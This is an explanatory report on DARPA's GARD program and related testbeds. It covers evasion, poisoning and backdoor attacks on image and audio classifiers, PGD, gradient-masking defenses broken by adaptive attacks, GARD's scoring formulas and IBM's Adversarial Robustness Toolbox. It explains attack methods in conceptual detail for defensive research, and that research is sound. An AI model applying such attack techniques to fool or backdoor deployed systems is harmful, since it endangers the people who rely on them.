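# DARPA's GARD program and government testbeds for evaluating adversarial robustness

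## How machine-learning systems are fooled, and why early tests of defenses misled (to 2018)

Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was a US research program on defending machine-learning systems against inputs designed to fool them. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced it in February 2019 and wound it down in 2024. GARD and a few related government efforts also built testbeds, which are shared software, data and attacks that let different people test the same model and compare results. The need for testbeds was clear by 2018, because researchers kept publishing defenses that did well in their own tests but failed when others attacked them.

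### Evasion, poisoning and backdoors

The models in question learn from labeled examples and then label new inputs. An attacker can interfere at either stage.

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained model at the time of use, so that the model gives a wrong output. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), DARPA's announcement of GARD, gives the standard example. An attacker altered only the appearance of a stop sign, in ways that would not confuse a human driver, and a self-driving car's model classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

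A poisoning attack tampers with training data to make the resulting model misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first cases to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters. To attack a spam filter, the attacker slips chosen messages into its training data, and the filter starts to block legitimate mail. Such damage is usually noticeable because the model also does badly on ordinary inputs.

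A backdoor is hidden behavior, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a street-sign model that classified stop signs as speed limits whenever a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, was on them. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model and accepts it if it reaches a target accuracy on held-back images. This ordinary acceptance test cannot catch the backdoor. Some of the damage survived even when they retrained the US model for Swedish signs, where the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

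A claim that a model resists attack means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can change. In the case of the altered stop sign, the attacker might want a speed-limit label, know the model's weights, have access to the sign but not the car, and be able to change the sign's surface but not the camera. In practice, the attacker's knowledge matters most. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. A transfer attack requires neither full knowledge of the model nor the ability to query it, because the attacker fools a substitute model and hopes that the same input fools the real one.

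Real attackers rarely have white-box knowledge. Testers assume it anyway, because they want to know how the model holds up in the worst case.

### Searching for the worst small change

An evasion attack is an optimization problem. A classifier with parameters θ gives each possible label a probability, and a loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how far its output for input x is from the correct label y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on y. Training adjusts θ to lower the loss. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the input to raise it:

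maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the attacker's budget. An ℓ∞ bound limits how much any one pixel can change. Researchers also use ℓ2 bounds, which limit the overall size of the change. For small color photographs, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Researchers use the bound as a proxy for whether a person would notice the change.

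Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse for this search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that it is about the strongest attack that gradients alone allow. It goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel raises the loss.
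3. Move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value (the "projection").
5. Repeat from step 2.

A toy model with only two pixels makes this concrete. Let a and b be the changes to the two pixels, and suppose that the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one is

m = 3 − 0.2a + 0.1b − 0.05ab

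The model is right as long as m is above zero, and the probability it gives the correct label is 1/(1 + e^−m). With a budget of 8 and steps of 3, PGD from the untouched image runs like this:

| Step | Direction for a, b | a | b | m | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 95% |
| 1 | up, down | 3 | −3 | 2.55 | 93% |
| 2 | up, up | 6 | 0 | 1.80 | 86% |
| 3 | up, up | 8 (cut from 9) | 3 | 0.50 | 62% |
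| 4 | up, up | 8 (cut from 11) | 6 | −0.40 | 40% |
| 5 | up, up | 8 (cut from 11) | 8 (cut from 9) | −1.00 | 27% |

The model misclassifies the image from step 4 on. The value of b first falls and then rises, because the best direction for one pixel depends on the current value of the other. A cruder attack that takes a single step of 8 from the start ends at a = 8, b = −8, where m is 3.8 and the model is more confident in the correct answer than before. PGD can also fail from a different starting point. From a = −5, b = −5, it moves to a = −8, b = −8 and gets stuck there with m at 0.6, so the label stays correct. A tester who made only that run would wrongly record the model as robust on this image.

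The same thing happens with real networks, though less starkly. Mądry and colleagues attacked a hardened network that classifies handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 93.2% when they used 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and fell to 89.3% when they used 100 steps and 20 starting points.

With two pixels, it is easy to check the four corners of the allowed square and confirm that PGD found the worst one. But an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 color values, and nobody can search that space exhaustively. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that adversarial accuracy (accuracy on attacked inputs, as opposed to benign accuracy on untouched ones) is therefore only an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it. When an attack fails, either the model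 is strong or the attack is weak, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### Adversarial training and its limits

The standard defense of the time was to train on attacks. Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the trainer's:

minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over allowed δ ]

In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images, then updates the model on the attacked versions with their correct labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as a regular one.

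On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. Its benign accuracy was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its adversarial accuracy was 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. In transfer attacks using seven-step PGD, its accuracy was 64.2% on inputs built on a separately trained copy and 86.0% on those built on an undefended copy. A robustness figure is close to useless without its threat model, because the same network can score anywhere from 46% to 86% depending on what the tester lets the attacker know and do.

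Adversarial training also protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped sharply when perturbations slightly exceeded the size limit used in training. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations gives only limited robustness under other measures of distance, though the digit network still resisted ℓ2 attacks fairly well. This training does not cover adversarial patches, which are printed or rendered patterns placed in a scene to make a vision model err, because a patch can change a few pixels by any amount while leaving the rest alone. For a military user, the patch is arguably the likelier threat, since an enemy can paint a vehicle but can seldom edit the pixels inside a camera.

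### Gradient masking and the broken defenses of 2018

Many researchers sought alternatives to adversarial training, but their defenses often interfered with the attack instead of fixing the model. In gradient masking, a defense leaves the model without useful gradients, while the inputs that fool it still exist. PGD then searches in poor directions, and the tester records a misleadingly high score.

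Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how common this was. They examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning venue, whose inventors claimed they withstood white-box attack. They left out two defenses with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. The attacks broke six of those seven completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and the seventh partially. One of the six was a method for detecting attacks, which its inventors had not proposed as a defense in itself.

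Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoded value changes in steps, which leaves attacks without a useful gradient to follow. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when they ran the model forward but replaced it with a smooth approximation when they computed gradients. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached on its own. The encoding had made the model less robust because the model had trained against a weak attack.

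Other defenses used randomness to hide gradients. One resized and padded each image at random before classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw was inaccurate for the next. Its inventors' best attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over many draws reduced accuracy to 0.0%. The team behind another randomized defense had tested it with only a single gradient step.

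These were adaptive attacks, redesigned using knowledge of the defense they targeted. Several of the defenses' inventors had tried to attack their own work but stopped too early. This is an easy mistake to make, because a defense can survive any number of attacks and still be broken by the next one.

The inventors' own tests of thermometer encoding had contained a warning sign, however. A transfer attack reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of a faulty attack: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling within the perturbation budget finds errors that PGD misses, or an attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero, even though it can replace the whole image.

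Adversarial training remained partly effective without masking gradients. Under attack, the network of Mądry and colleagues was 47% accurate, and a related method was 15% accurate against perturbations limited to half the size. Checking the defenses took a lot of work because only four of the nine teams had released complete source code, and Athalye and colleagues had to reimplement defenses before they could attack them. Shared libraries such as IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox can save much of that work by storing known attacks for anyone to run, but somebody still has to design an adaptive attack for each new defense.

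### Adversarial accuracy since 2018

The standard benchmark is now RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. In April 2026, the best adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 budget was 73.71%. The network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, close to their own figure, so their original test was hard enough. An undefended network scored 0.0%.

That is a gain of about thirty points, but progress has slowed. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top model in 2024 on 300 million synthetic images, and no entry on the list is newer than 2024, though this may partly reflect fewer submissions. The researchers estimate that adversarial accuracy would level off near 90% however large the model, and that human-level performance would take some 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of today's processors. People also scored only about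 90% in their small study because some perturbations change what the picture shows, so a perfect score is the wrong target.

Defended models are still less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard with the best undefended one and found that their accuracy on such inputs was 12 points lower on average. Some of that gap comes from weaker network designs; against undefended models of the same or similar design, it was 7.6 points.

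Researchers have not settled why tiny changes are enough to fool a network. Salvatore and colleagues suggest a geometric reason. The images that a standard network confidently assigns to one class spread over about 3,060 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, while natural pictures of that class occupy around 20. Any image is therefore close to images that the network confidently assigns to every other class. The most robust networks they examined had the same problem to a lesser degree.

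Fixed tests can still overstate a defense's robustness, though by less than before. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first. The gradient-replacement trick from 2018 cut its score to 73.10%, and it now ranks second. Researchers have at least learned to check for such problems. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a November study of adversarial training that needs less computation, uses the same budget and the same set of attacks, and checks for signs of gradient masking.

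All these figures describe models tested on their own with tiny photographs, whereas the Pentagon has to test whole systems. Developmental testing looks for faults in a system and checks it against its specifications while it is being built. In operational testing, as defined in DoD's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), typical military users operate a production-representative system under realistic combat conditions. An adversarial accuracy score can be used directly in developmental testing, but operational testing also has to establish whether a fooled model would cause its users to fail their mission.

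## What DARPA asked for in 2019: GARD's goals, scores and targets

GARD began as basic research, far removed from both kinds of military testing. DARPA published the program's solicitation, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019, reference number HR001119S0026), on February 12, 2019. In DARPA's view, defenders were losing an arms race in which each new defense prompted a better attack, and researchers were starting to suspect that good defenses were much harder to design than attacks. DARPA considered adversarial training promising but slow and too narrow, and it did not want more defenses against single attacks.

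### Three objectives and three phases

DARPA gave the program three objectives:

1. Create a theory of why attacks fool models and what makes a model defensible.
2. Develop general defenses that work against broad categories of attack.
3. Build a testbed, and use it to find out which defense works best in a particular situation with the resources available.

DARPA was open to defenses from any source. When it announced the program, the program's manager, Hava Siegelmann, gave the example of the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better the next time. But teams would get credit only for protecting models, not for biological realism itself.

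The third objective called for tests built around scenarios, each of which specifies a task, dataset, model, threat model and set of metrics. In one phase 1 task, for example, a model had to tell apart 20 speakers with the same accent and language.

The threat model belongs in the package because people test robustness for different reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for researchers published the same month, contrasts defending a spam detector from an attacker who has no direct access to the model with measuring the worst-case performance of a self-driving car's vision system. These goals need very different tests. With a separate threat model for each scenario, DARPA could run both kinds of test on one testbed.

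Every team building defenses had to cover still images plus audio, video or both. Much of the earlier work used pictures too simple to show how a defense would perform in a large system, so DARPA asked for datasets on the scale of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labeled photographs. It also wanted at least one physical-world test in each phase, because some defenses only guard against changes to an image already inside the system and don't protect against physical changes, such as a sticker on a street sign.

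The plan covered 48 months. Phase 1 (12 months) dealt with models that use a single sensor, such as one camera or microphone. Phase 2 (18 months) added multiple sensors of the same kind, backdoors and combinations of attacks. Phase 3 (18 months) combined different kinds of sensors and added defenses that adapt as they run. DARPA also treated black-box attacks as a step up for phase 2 and white-box attacks as a step up for phase 3, even though researchers were already using white-box attacks to judge defenses in 2018. By the end of the program, DARPA wanted a testbed ready for other organizations to use.

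### Who built, who tested and who paid

The researchers whose defenses failed in 2018 had tested those defenses themselves. DARPA divided GARD's work among three groups. Several teams would develop theory and defenses, and another would build the testbed, including the attacks and the baseline defenses for comparison. An organization could bid for both kinds of work but win only one, because DARPA wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. A government evaluator, which DARPA recruited separately, would design the scenarios and run the evaluations.

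This kept developers from evaluating their own defenses. However, teams would learn the scenarios well before each evaluation and could help shape them, which gave them time to prepare sensible defenses but also to tune those defenses to the test.

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the defense teams. Intel was the team's prime contractor for what it called a four-year, "multimillion-dollar" effort. In phase 1, they worked on detecting objects through coherence, or whether a model's detections fit together across space, time and meaning. A stop sign that turns into a speed limit sign for a single frame of video would fail this check. Some press coverage, such as Biometric Update's *Intel takes the lead on DARPA effort to end machine learning spoofing*, wrongly described Intel as the prime contractor for all of GARD. The same article cited a report that 15 other organizations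 would take part, including IBM, SRI International, Johns Hopkins University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, lists five organizations behind the tools that GARD made public: the defense technology company Two Six Technologies, IBM, the University of Chicago, Google Research and MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Cooper (2021) reported in *DARPA Initiative Open Sources Tools Repository for AI Adversarial Defenses Evaluation* that MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios for the testbed. This is roughly the job that the solicitation gave to the government evaluator. Siegelmann had left and Bruce Draper was managing the program by the time DARPA (2021) announced the release of the tools.

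The public budget figures for GARD are incomplete. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists the program under basic research, with $6.1 million for fiscal 2019 and a request for $17.2 million for fiscal 2020, about 8% of what DARPA sought that year for mathematics and computer science. The Pentagon requested another $10 million for fiscal 2024, the program's last year, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). These figures total about $33 million but leave out fiscal 2021 to 2023, when most of the work took place, so the whole program probably cost a good deal more.

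### The two main scores

DARPA built its scores from four measurements of accuracy on the same task:

- N is the accuracy of the undefended model with no attack.
- P is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- B is the accuracy under attack with a baseline defense, meaning an existing method such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.
- M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

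The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

It is 0 if the defense does nothing and 1 if the defended model is as accurate under attack as the undefended model is without one. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the new defense's gain with the baseline's:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Any value above 1 means that the new defense beats the baseline.

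Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and an attack cuts this to 20%. The baseline defense brings accuracy back up to 50%, and a new defense brings it up to 65%. Then N = 0.80, P = 0.20, B = 0.50 and M = 0.65, which gives

DFOM = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

DIBD = 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5

The new defense restores three-quarters of the loss, and gains one and a half times as much as the baseline.

Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy on untouched inputs. A defense that keeps that accuracy at 80% gets the same DFOM as one that lowers it to 66%, if both are 65% accurate under attack. A user who is rarely attacked would much prefer the first.

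Besides the two scores, DARPA planned to look at false alarms, running time, energy use, the resources used in training and how much access an attack needs. A defense could beat its target and still be impractical because it needed too much computing power.

### Targets that depend on the baseline

Teams had to exceed the following values. The DFOM target was the same for images, sound and video, but the DIBD target was not:

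| | DFOM | DIBD for images | DIBD for sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Phase 2 | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| Phase 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

The defense in the example meets both image targets for phase 1. In phase 2, its DFOM of 0.75 meets the target, but its DIBD of 1.5 does not.

In fact, no defense could pass phase 2 in that example. To see why, note that the baseline has a DFOM of its own, (B − P) / (N − P), which is 0.5 here. Dividing the new defense's DFOM by the baseline's makes N − P cancel:

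DFOM of new defense / DFOM of baseline = (M − P) / (B − P) = DIBD

So the only information DIBD adds to DFOM is how well the baseline did. Unless the model does better under attack than it originally did without one, DFOM cannot exceed 1, and DIBD cannot exceed 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM. If the baseline restores half of the loss, a perfect defense gets a DIBD of exactly 2, which does not meet the target of more than 2.

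The phase 3 image target can be met only if the baseline restores less than a third of the loss. The sound and video targets can be met only if the baseline restores less than 10% in phase 2 and less than 1% in phase 3.

Results on CIFAR-10 suggest that even the image targets were hard to reach. In RobustBench's figures from April 2026, an undefended network scores 0.0% under attack, the baseline defense by Mądry and colleagues 44.04% and the best defense 73.71%. If we take 95% as the accuracy without attack, the best defense has a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67. It would meet the phase 2 target for DFOM but miss the one for DIBD, more than two years after GARD was due to finish. A DIBD of 3 is impossible on CIFAR-10 because the baseline already restores 46% of the accuracy lost to attack. GARD used other datasets, on which the baseline may be weaker, so this is only a rough guide.

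DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, reasoning that the baseline's score already reflects how hard a scenario is to defend. This has some merit, because a gain of 20 points means more where existing methods fail. But the score also rewards a team for picking a problem that others have neglected. Audio was such a problem in 2019, when DARPA knew of no published physical attacks on audio models and no defenses against them. The target of 100 makes sense only if DARPA expected the baseline to be nearly useless.

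With a baseline that weak, DIBD also becomes unstable. If N stays at 0.80 and P at 0.20, a new defense for sound that reaches 0.78 has a DFOM of 0.97. Its DIBD is 116 if the baseline gets 205 out of 1,000 clips right, which passes phase 3, but 58 if the baseline gets 210 right, which fails by a wide margin. If the baseline gets 200 right, DIBD is undefined. Random variation in which clips are chosen can easily shift a score by more than five clips in a thousand.

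Because both scores would vary with the inputs testers drew, DARPA asked for histograms as well as single numbers, and wrote that the targets "must be in the 90th percentile" of values from random samples. This rule is ambiguous. If testers score a defense on 100 random batches of images, the literal rule lets it pass when about ten batches reach the target, but DARPA may well have meant that 90 should.

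### How a weak attack flatters a defense

DARPA also listed some simpler quantities, including N − M, the accuracy still missing once the defense is in place. It warned that N − M "can be gamed by use of a weak attack and weak defense". If an attack only lowers accuracy from 80% to 78% and the defense does nothing, N − M is 2 points, which makes the defense look excellent. DFOM would be zero in this case because it measures the gain from the defense.

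But DFOM does not help when an attack is strong against the undefended model and weak against the defense. This was the usual problem in 2018, and thermometer encoding is an example. Its GARD scores can be estimated using roughly 95% for N, 0% for P and 50% for B, the level that adversarial training reached on its own. With the 80% that its inventors reported, thermometer encoding would get a DFOM of 0.84 and a DIBD of 1.6, easily passing phase 1. With the 30% that Athalye and colleagues found using an adaptive attack, it would get 0.32 and 0.6. It would still just pass on DFOM, but the DIBD shows that it is worse than the baseline. Having both scores is therefore useful, but adaptive attacks matter more, because without one both scores were high.

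One remedy is to report how much less a defense helps under adaptive attacks. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how a robot's surroundings will respond to its actions, does this with an "adaptive gap", which is a defense's average recovery under non-adaptive attacks minus its average recovery under adaptive ones. A large gap means that much of the defense's apparent benefit came from testing it against weak attacks. The same subtraction on thermometer encoding's two DFOM values gives a little over 0.5. GARD's main scores had no such term, so they could be no more reliable than the attacks the evaluators chose.

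### What DARPA excluded

DARPA limited that choice of attacks by requiring defenses to face those in the published literature, including any that appeared during the four years. Teams were not to invent new attacks to advance their research. If the literature proved insufficient, the government would renegotiate the work. The rule let everyone look up the attacks and rerun them, and it kept the program from becoming a major source of new ones.

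However, this was a poor fit for adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a particular defense, because no such attack has been published when a team invents a new defense. Evaluators could still reuse published techniques, such as averaging gradients over many random draws. DARPA told the testbed team to adapt known attacks to the scenarios, and gave physical-world and black-box conditions as examples. It did not mention adapting them to a particular defense, the step that had mattered most in 2018.

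DARPA also excluded attacks on military systems and any extension to military datasets. It did not want the scenarios to imitate any specific system in use, and asked the testbed team to concentrate on factors that matter to real systems in general. This was consistent with GARD's status as basic research. DARPA expected to place no restrictions on publication, which made it much easier for companies and universities to release their code and for outsiders to check it. Because of these exclusions, GARD's scores would be of little use for predicting how well a military model would perform on, say, drone images of a painted vehicle. Anyone who wanted to test that with GARD's testbed would have to supply the images, the model and a realistic threat model.

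GARD's other large exclusion was ordinary cybersecurity, which DARPA thought other programs could handle better. GARD dealt with weaknesses that come from the machine-learning model itself. Poisoning the training data was therefore in scope, but stealing that data or breaking into a computer to replace the finished model was not. These boundaries are reasonable for a research program, but a real attacker will take whichever route is easiest, so a system whose model earned a perfect DFOM could still be compromised with a stolen password.

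## The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox: a shared library of attacks and defenses (2018–2026)

DARPA wanted defenses tested against published attacks, so GARD needed working code for those attacks. Much of it already existed in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a free Python library of attacks and defenses that IBM released in 2018. DARPA paid IBM to extend the library.

### From IBM to the Linux Foundation

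Researchers were already sharing attack code by then, because robustness scores depend on it. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which describes an early library, warned that high accuracy under attack might come from a robust model or from a weak implementation of the attack. The library's developers thought standard code would remove this doubt. The broken defenses of 2018 showed that this was too optimistic, but inconsistent implementations were a real problem. *Foolbox* (2017), which describes another library, noted that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details, so their results are not directly comparable.

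IBM launched ART in April 2018. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, most of them at IBM's research laboratory in Ireland, described its design in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018). According to IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, the early library was mainly for image recognition. Version 1.0, released in 2019, added support for simpler models, such as decision trees, and for data in tables, the form business data often takes.

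In 2020, IBM donated ART to LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's AI body, which announced the move in *3 Trusted AI Toolkits Join LF AI as Newest Incubation Projects* (2020). By December 2021, 343 people had contributed to the code, according to LF AI & Data. The organizations involved included Microsoft, General Motors and several GARD participants, but an IBM researcher still led the project.

GARD funded the library during the same period. On the project's GitHub page, Trusted-AI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.19*, the developers acknowledge a DARPA contract for part of the work. Nathalie Baracaldo Angel, a manager at IBM, told VentureBeat that DARPA had funded IBM to maintain and extend the library. ART had begun as a way for academics to share code, and DARPA hoped to turn it into a "definitive standard".

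Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, said in the Open Source Initiative podcast episode *How to secure AI systems* that ART was for people who build AI systems, while Armory, GARD's test platform, was for people who test them. In practice the two overlap, because Armory gets most of its attacks from ART.

### Wrappers, attacks and defenses

Models built with different software, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, need different commands. ART wraps each model in a layer of code that gives them all the same interface. The wrapper has one command for predictions and others for gradients, including the loss gradient that PGD needs. A programmer can therefore write an attack once and run it on any wrapped model that has gradients. If a tester can only query a model, ART can wrap it as a plain function, which is enough for black-box attacks.

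An attack in ART is an object that holds a wrapped model and the attack's settings. The tester gives it a batch of inputs, and it returns altered inputs of the same shape. The tester then runs the model on the altered inputs and counts the errors. Since these inputs are ordinary images or sounds, the tester can also save them and try them on a second model, which is called a transfer attack.

Defenses can act at four points:

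- **Input:** Some defenses clean up an image before the model sees it, for example by compressing or smoothing it.
- **Training:** Adversarial training is the main example.
- **Output:** These defenses round or blur the probabilities that a model reports, mostly to make it harder to copy.
- **Detection:** Detectors flag suspicious inputs, or training examples that look poisoned.

ART also has two of the techniques that Athalye and colleagues used to break defenses in 2018. One wrapper substitutes an approximation when an input defense has no usable gradient, and another averages gradients over many random transformations. The library includes thermometer encoding, one of the defenses they broke, so a defense's presence in ART doesn't mean it works.

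### One PGD test, setting by setting

IBM's *Projected Gradient Descent*, part of the documentation for HEART, the Pentagon's subset of ART, gives results for a model that classifies aerial photographs of disaster areas. A test like this has five steps:

1. Wrap the model, and state the shape of its inputs and the range of its pixel values.
2. Measure benign accuracy. In IBM's test, it was 81.39% on 1,000 images.
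3. Create a PGD attack on the wrapped model and choose its settings.
4. Generate the altered images. This took about an hour on an ordinary processor and 23 minutes on a graphics processor.
5. Measure accuracy on the altered images. It was 46.4%.

The last figure depends heavily on step 3. The defaults below come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* documentation.

| Setting | Default | How it changes the result |
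|---|---|---|
| Perturbation size (ε) | 0.3 | A larger budget lowers accuracy |
| Step size | 0.1 | Small steps may not get far enough, and large ones overshoot |
| Iterations | 100 | With too few, the attack stops before it succeeds |
| Random starts | 0 | Extra starts help the attack escape dead ends |
| Random seed | No such setting | Determines where any random starts fall |

The toolbox's default perturbation size of 0.3 can produce misleading results because its effect depends on how pixel values are scaled. If they run from 0 to 1, 0.3 equals 76.5 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, nearly ten times the standard budget of 8, and almost any model would look fragile. If they run from 0 to 255, it is less than a third of one brightness step, so almost any model would look robust.

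A tester who lowers ε to 8/255 also has to lower the step size, because the default step of 0.1, or 25.5/255, is more than three times that budget. Otherwise PGD can miss a failure, as it does in the two-pixel model used earlier to explain the attack. With a budget of 8 and steps of 25.5, PGD moves from the untouched image to a = 8, b = −8, then to a = −8, b = 8, and keeps alternating between those two points. The margin m is 3.8 at the first point and 8.6 at the second, so the model seems safe, although it fails at a = 8, b = 8.

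Without random starts, PGD begins at the original image and needs no seed. A tester who adds random starts must fix the seed in the underlying software, or a rerun will begin from different points.

Unless the tester supplies the correct labels, ART pushes each image away from the label the model first gave it. If that label was wrong, the attack can push the image toward the correct one and raise the model's score. When benign accuracy is only about 81%, this could affect up to about 19% of images.

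IBM repeated the test on 1,000 images five months later, on a graphics processor, and got 46.6%, close to the earlier result. Its two runs on 10,000 images are harder to interpret because benign accuracy fell from 83.46% in the first to 81.28% in the second, so something besides the attack must have changed. IBM's results table also omits the perturbation size, which readers would need to compare the 46.4% with scores from elsewhere.

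In the same table, a larger version of the classifier had a benign accuracy of 82.02%, slightly better than the small one, but only 33.57% under attack. If IBM attacked both with the same settings, someone choosing between them on benign accuracy alone would pick the one that is easier to fool.

### What ART covers and what GARD added

ART covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and inference attacks. Extraction attacks copy a model by querying it many times. Inference attacks uncover facts about the training data, such as whether it included a certain person's record. GARD focused mainly on evasion and poisoning.

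Trusted-AI's *Releases* does not link features to funding, so it is hard to say exactly what GARD paid for, but many of the additions it lists for versions 1.13 to 1.17 fit the program's needs. Earlier work had concentrated on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. These versions extended support for object detectors, which find and label each object in a scene and are closer to what a military drone would use. Version 1.14 added four poisoning attacks, which can make a detector mislabel one object, mislabel every object, report nonexistent objects or miss real ones.

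The same releases added more certified defenses, which come with a mathematical guarantee against a stated kind of attack. In one method, interval bound propagation, the software passes the full range of allowed pixel values through the network and checks whether the correct label always scores highest. The guarantee doesn't depend on how hard a tester tried to break the model. But it covers only the stated perturbations, and the calculated ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the method often fails to certify models that are robust.

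The release notes also record bugs that could have changed scores. Version 1.14.0 added a loss function for Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, but put the predictions and the correct labels in the wrong order. Version 1.14.1 fixed this. Other fixes corrected code that had swapped the height and width of backdoor triggers. Any robustness score from ART should therefore be reported with the version used.

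### How strong are ART's attacks?

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 attack implementations from six libraries, including ART, and from the original researchers' code. Each implementation ran with mostly default settings and could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both predictions and gradient calculations.

They scored an attack by how close it came to the smallest successful change that any of the attacks had found for each image. Suppose the smallest known changes to three images have sizes 2, 4 and 6. The upper limit for scoring is 6, the size at which all three images have been successfully attacked. The best known changes are 4, 2 and 0 below that limit, for a total of 6. An attack that finds changes of size 4 for each of the first two images and fails on the third gets 2, 2 and 0, for a total of 4. Its score is 4/6, or 67%.

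On CIFAR-10, with a limit on the sum of all pixel changes (an ℓ1 bound), the original version of Auto-PGD scored 90.9% and ART's version scored 26%. Under the more common ℓ∞ bound, the gap was smaller, at 97.5% against 77.5%. In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues used the 26% figure to warn against relying on ready-made attacks without checking them.

The warning is fair, but the figure overstates ART's weakness. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART's Auto-PGD and one in the original. Because the number of passes was capped, the extra starts used up the allowance before the search reached smaller perturbations. At a fixed perturbation size with no cap, the extra starts would make the attack slower but no weaker, and might make it stronger.

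Original code can also be an unreliable reference. On ImageNet, the original Auto-PGD scored 39.1% under the ℓ∞ bound, while another library's version scored 97%, apparently because its default loss function was different. No single implementation matched the best known results everywhere. A careful tester would run several and count an image as safe only if none of them succeeds against it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

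AutoAttack, the test behind the RobustBench leaderboard, works this way. It counts an image as correctly classified only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Users have nothing to tune, and RobustBench fixes the dataset and the perturbation size, so its scores are directly comparable. Cinà and colleagues object that benchmarks of this kind test a model at a single, arbitrary perturbation size and often ignore how much computation the attacks need.

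ART also has an attack called AutoAttack, but it differs from the one RobustBench uses. ART's version runs five attacks by default, including ordinary PGD and an older method called DeepFool, at a budget of 0.3, and users can substitute other attacks. Its scores should therefore not be compared with RobustBench scores.

RobustBench is the better choice for a new image classifier because it gives a single score on a public scale, which is hard to misread. It doesn't test whether a patch on a truck will hide the truck from a detector, or whether a speech model has a backdoor. ART can run those tests, but it leaves the data, threat model and settings to the tester, so two teams' scores are comparable only if they agree on these first. GARD used Armory to standardize them.

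### Adaptive attacks

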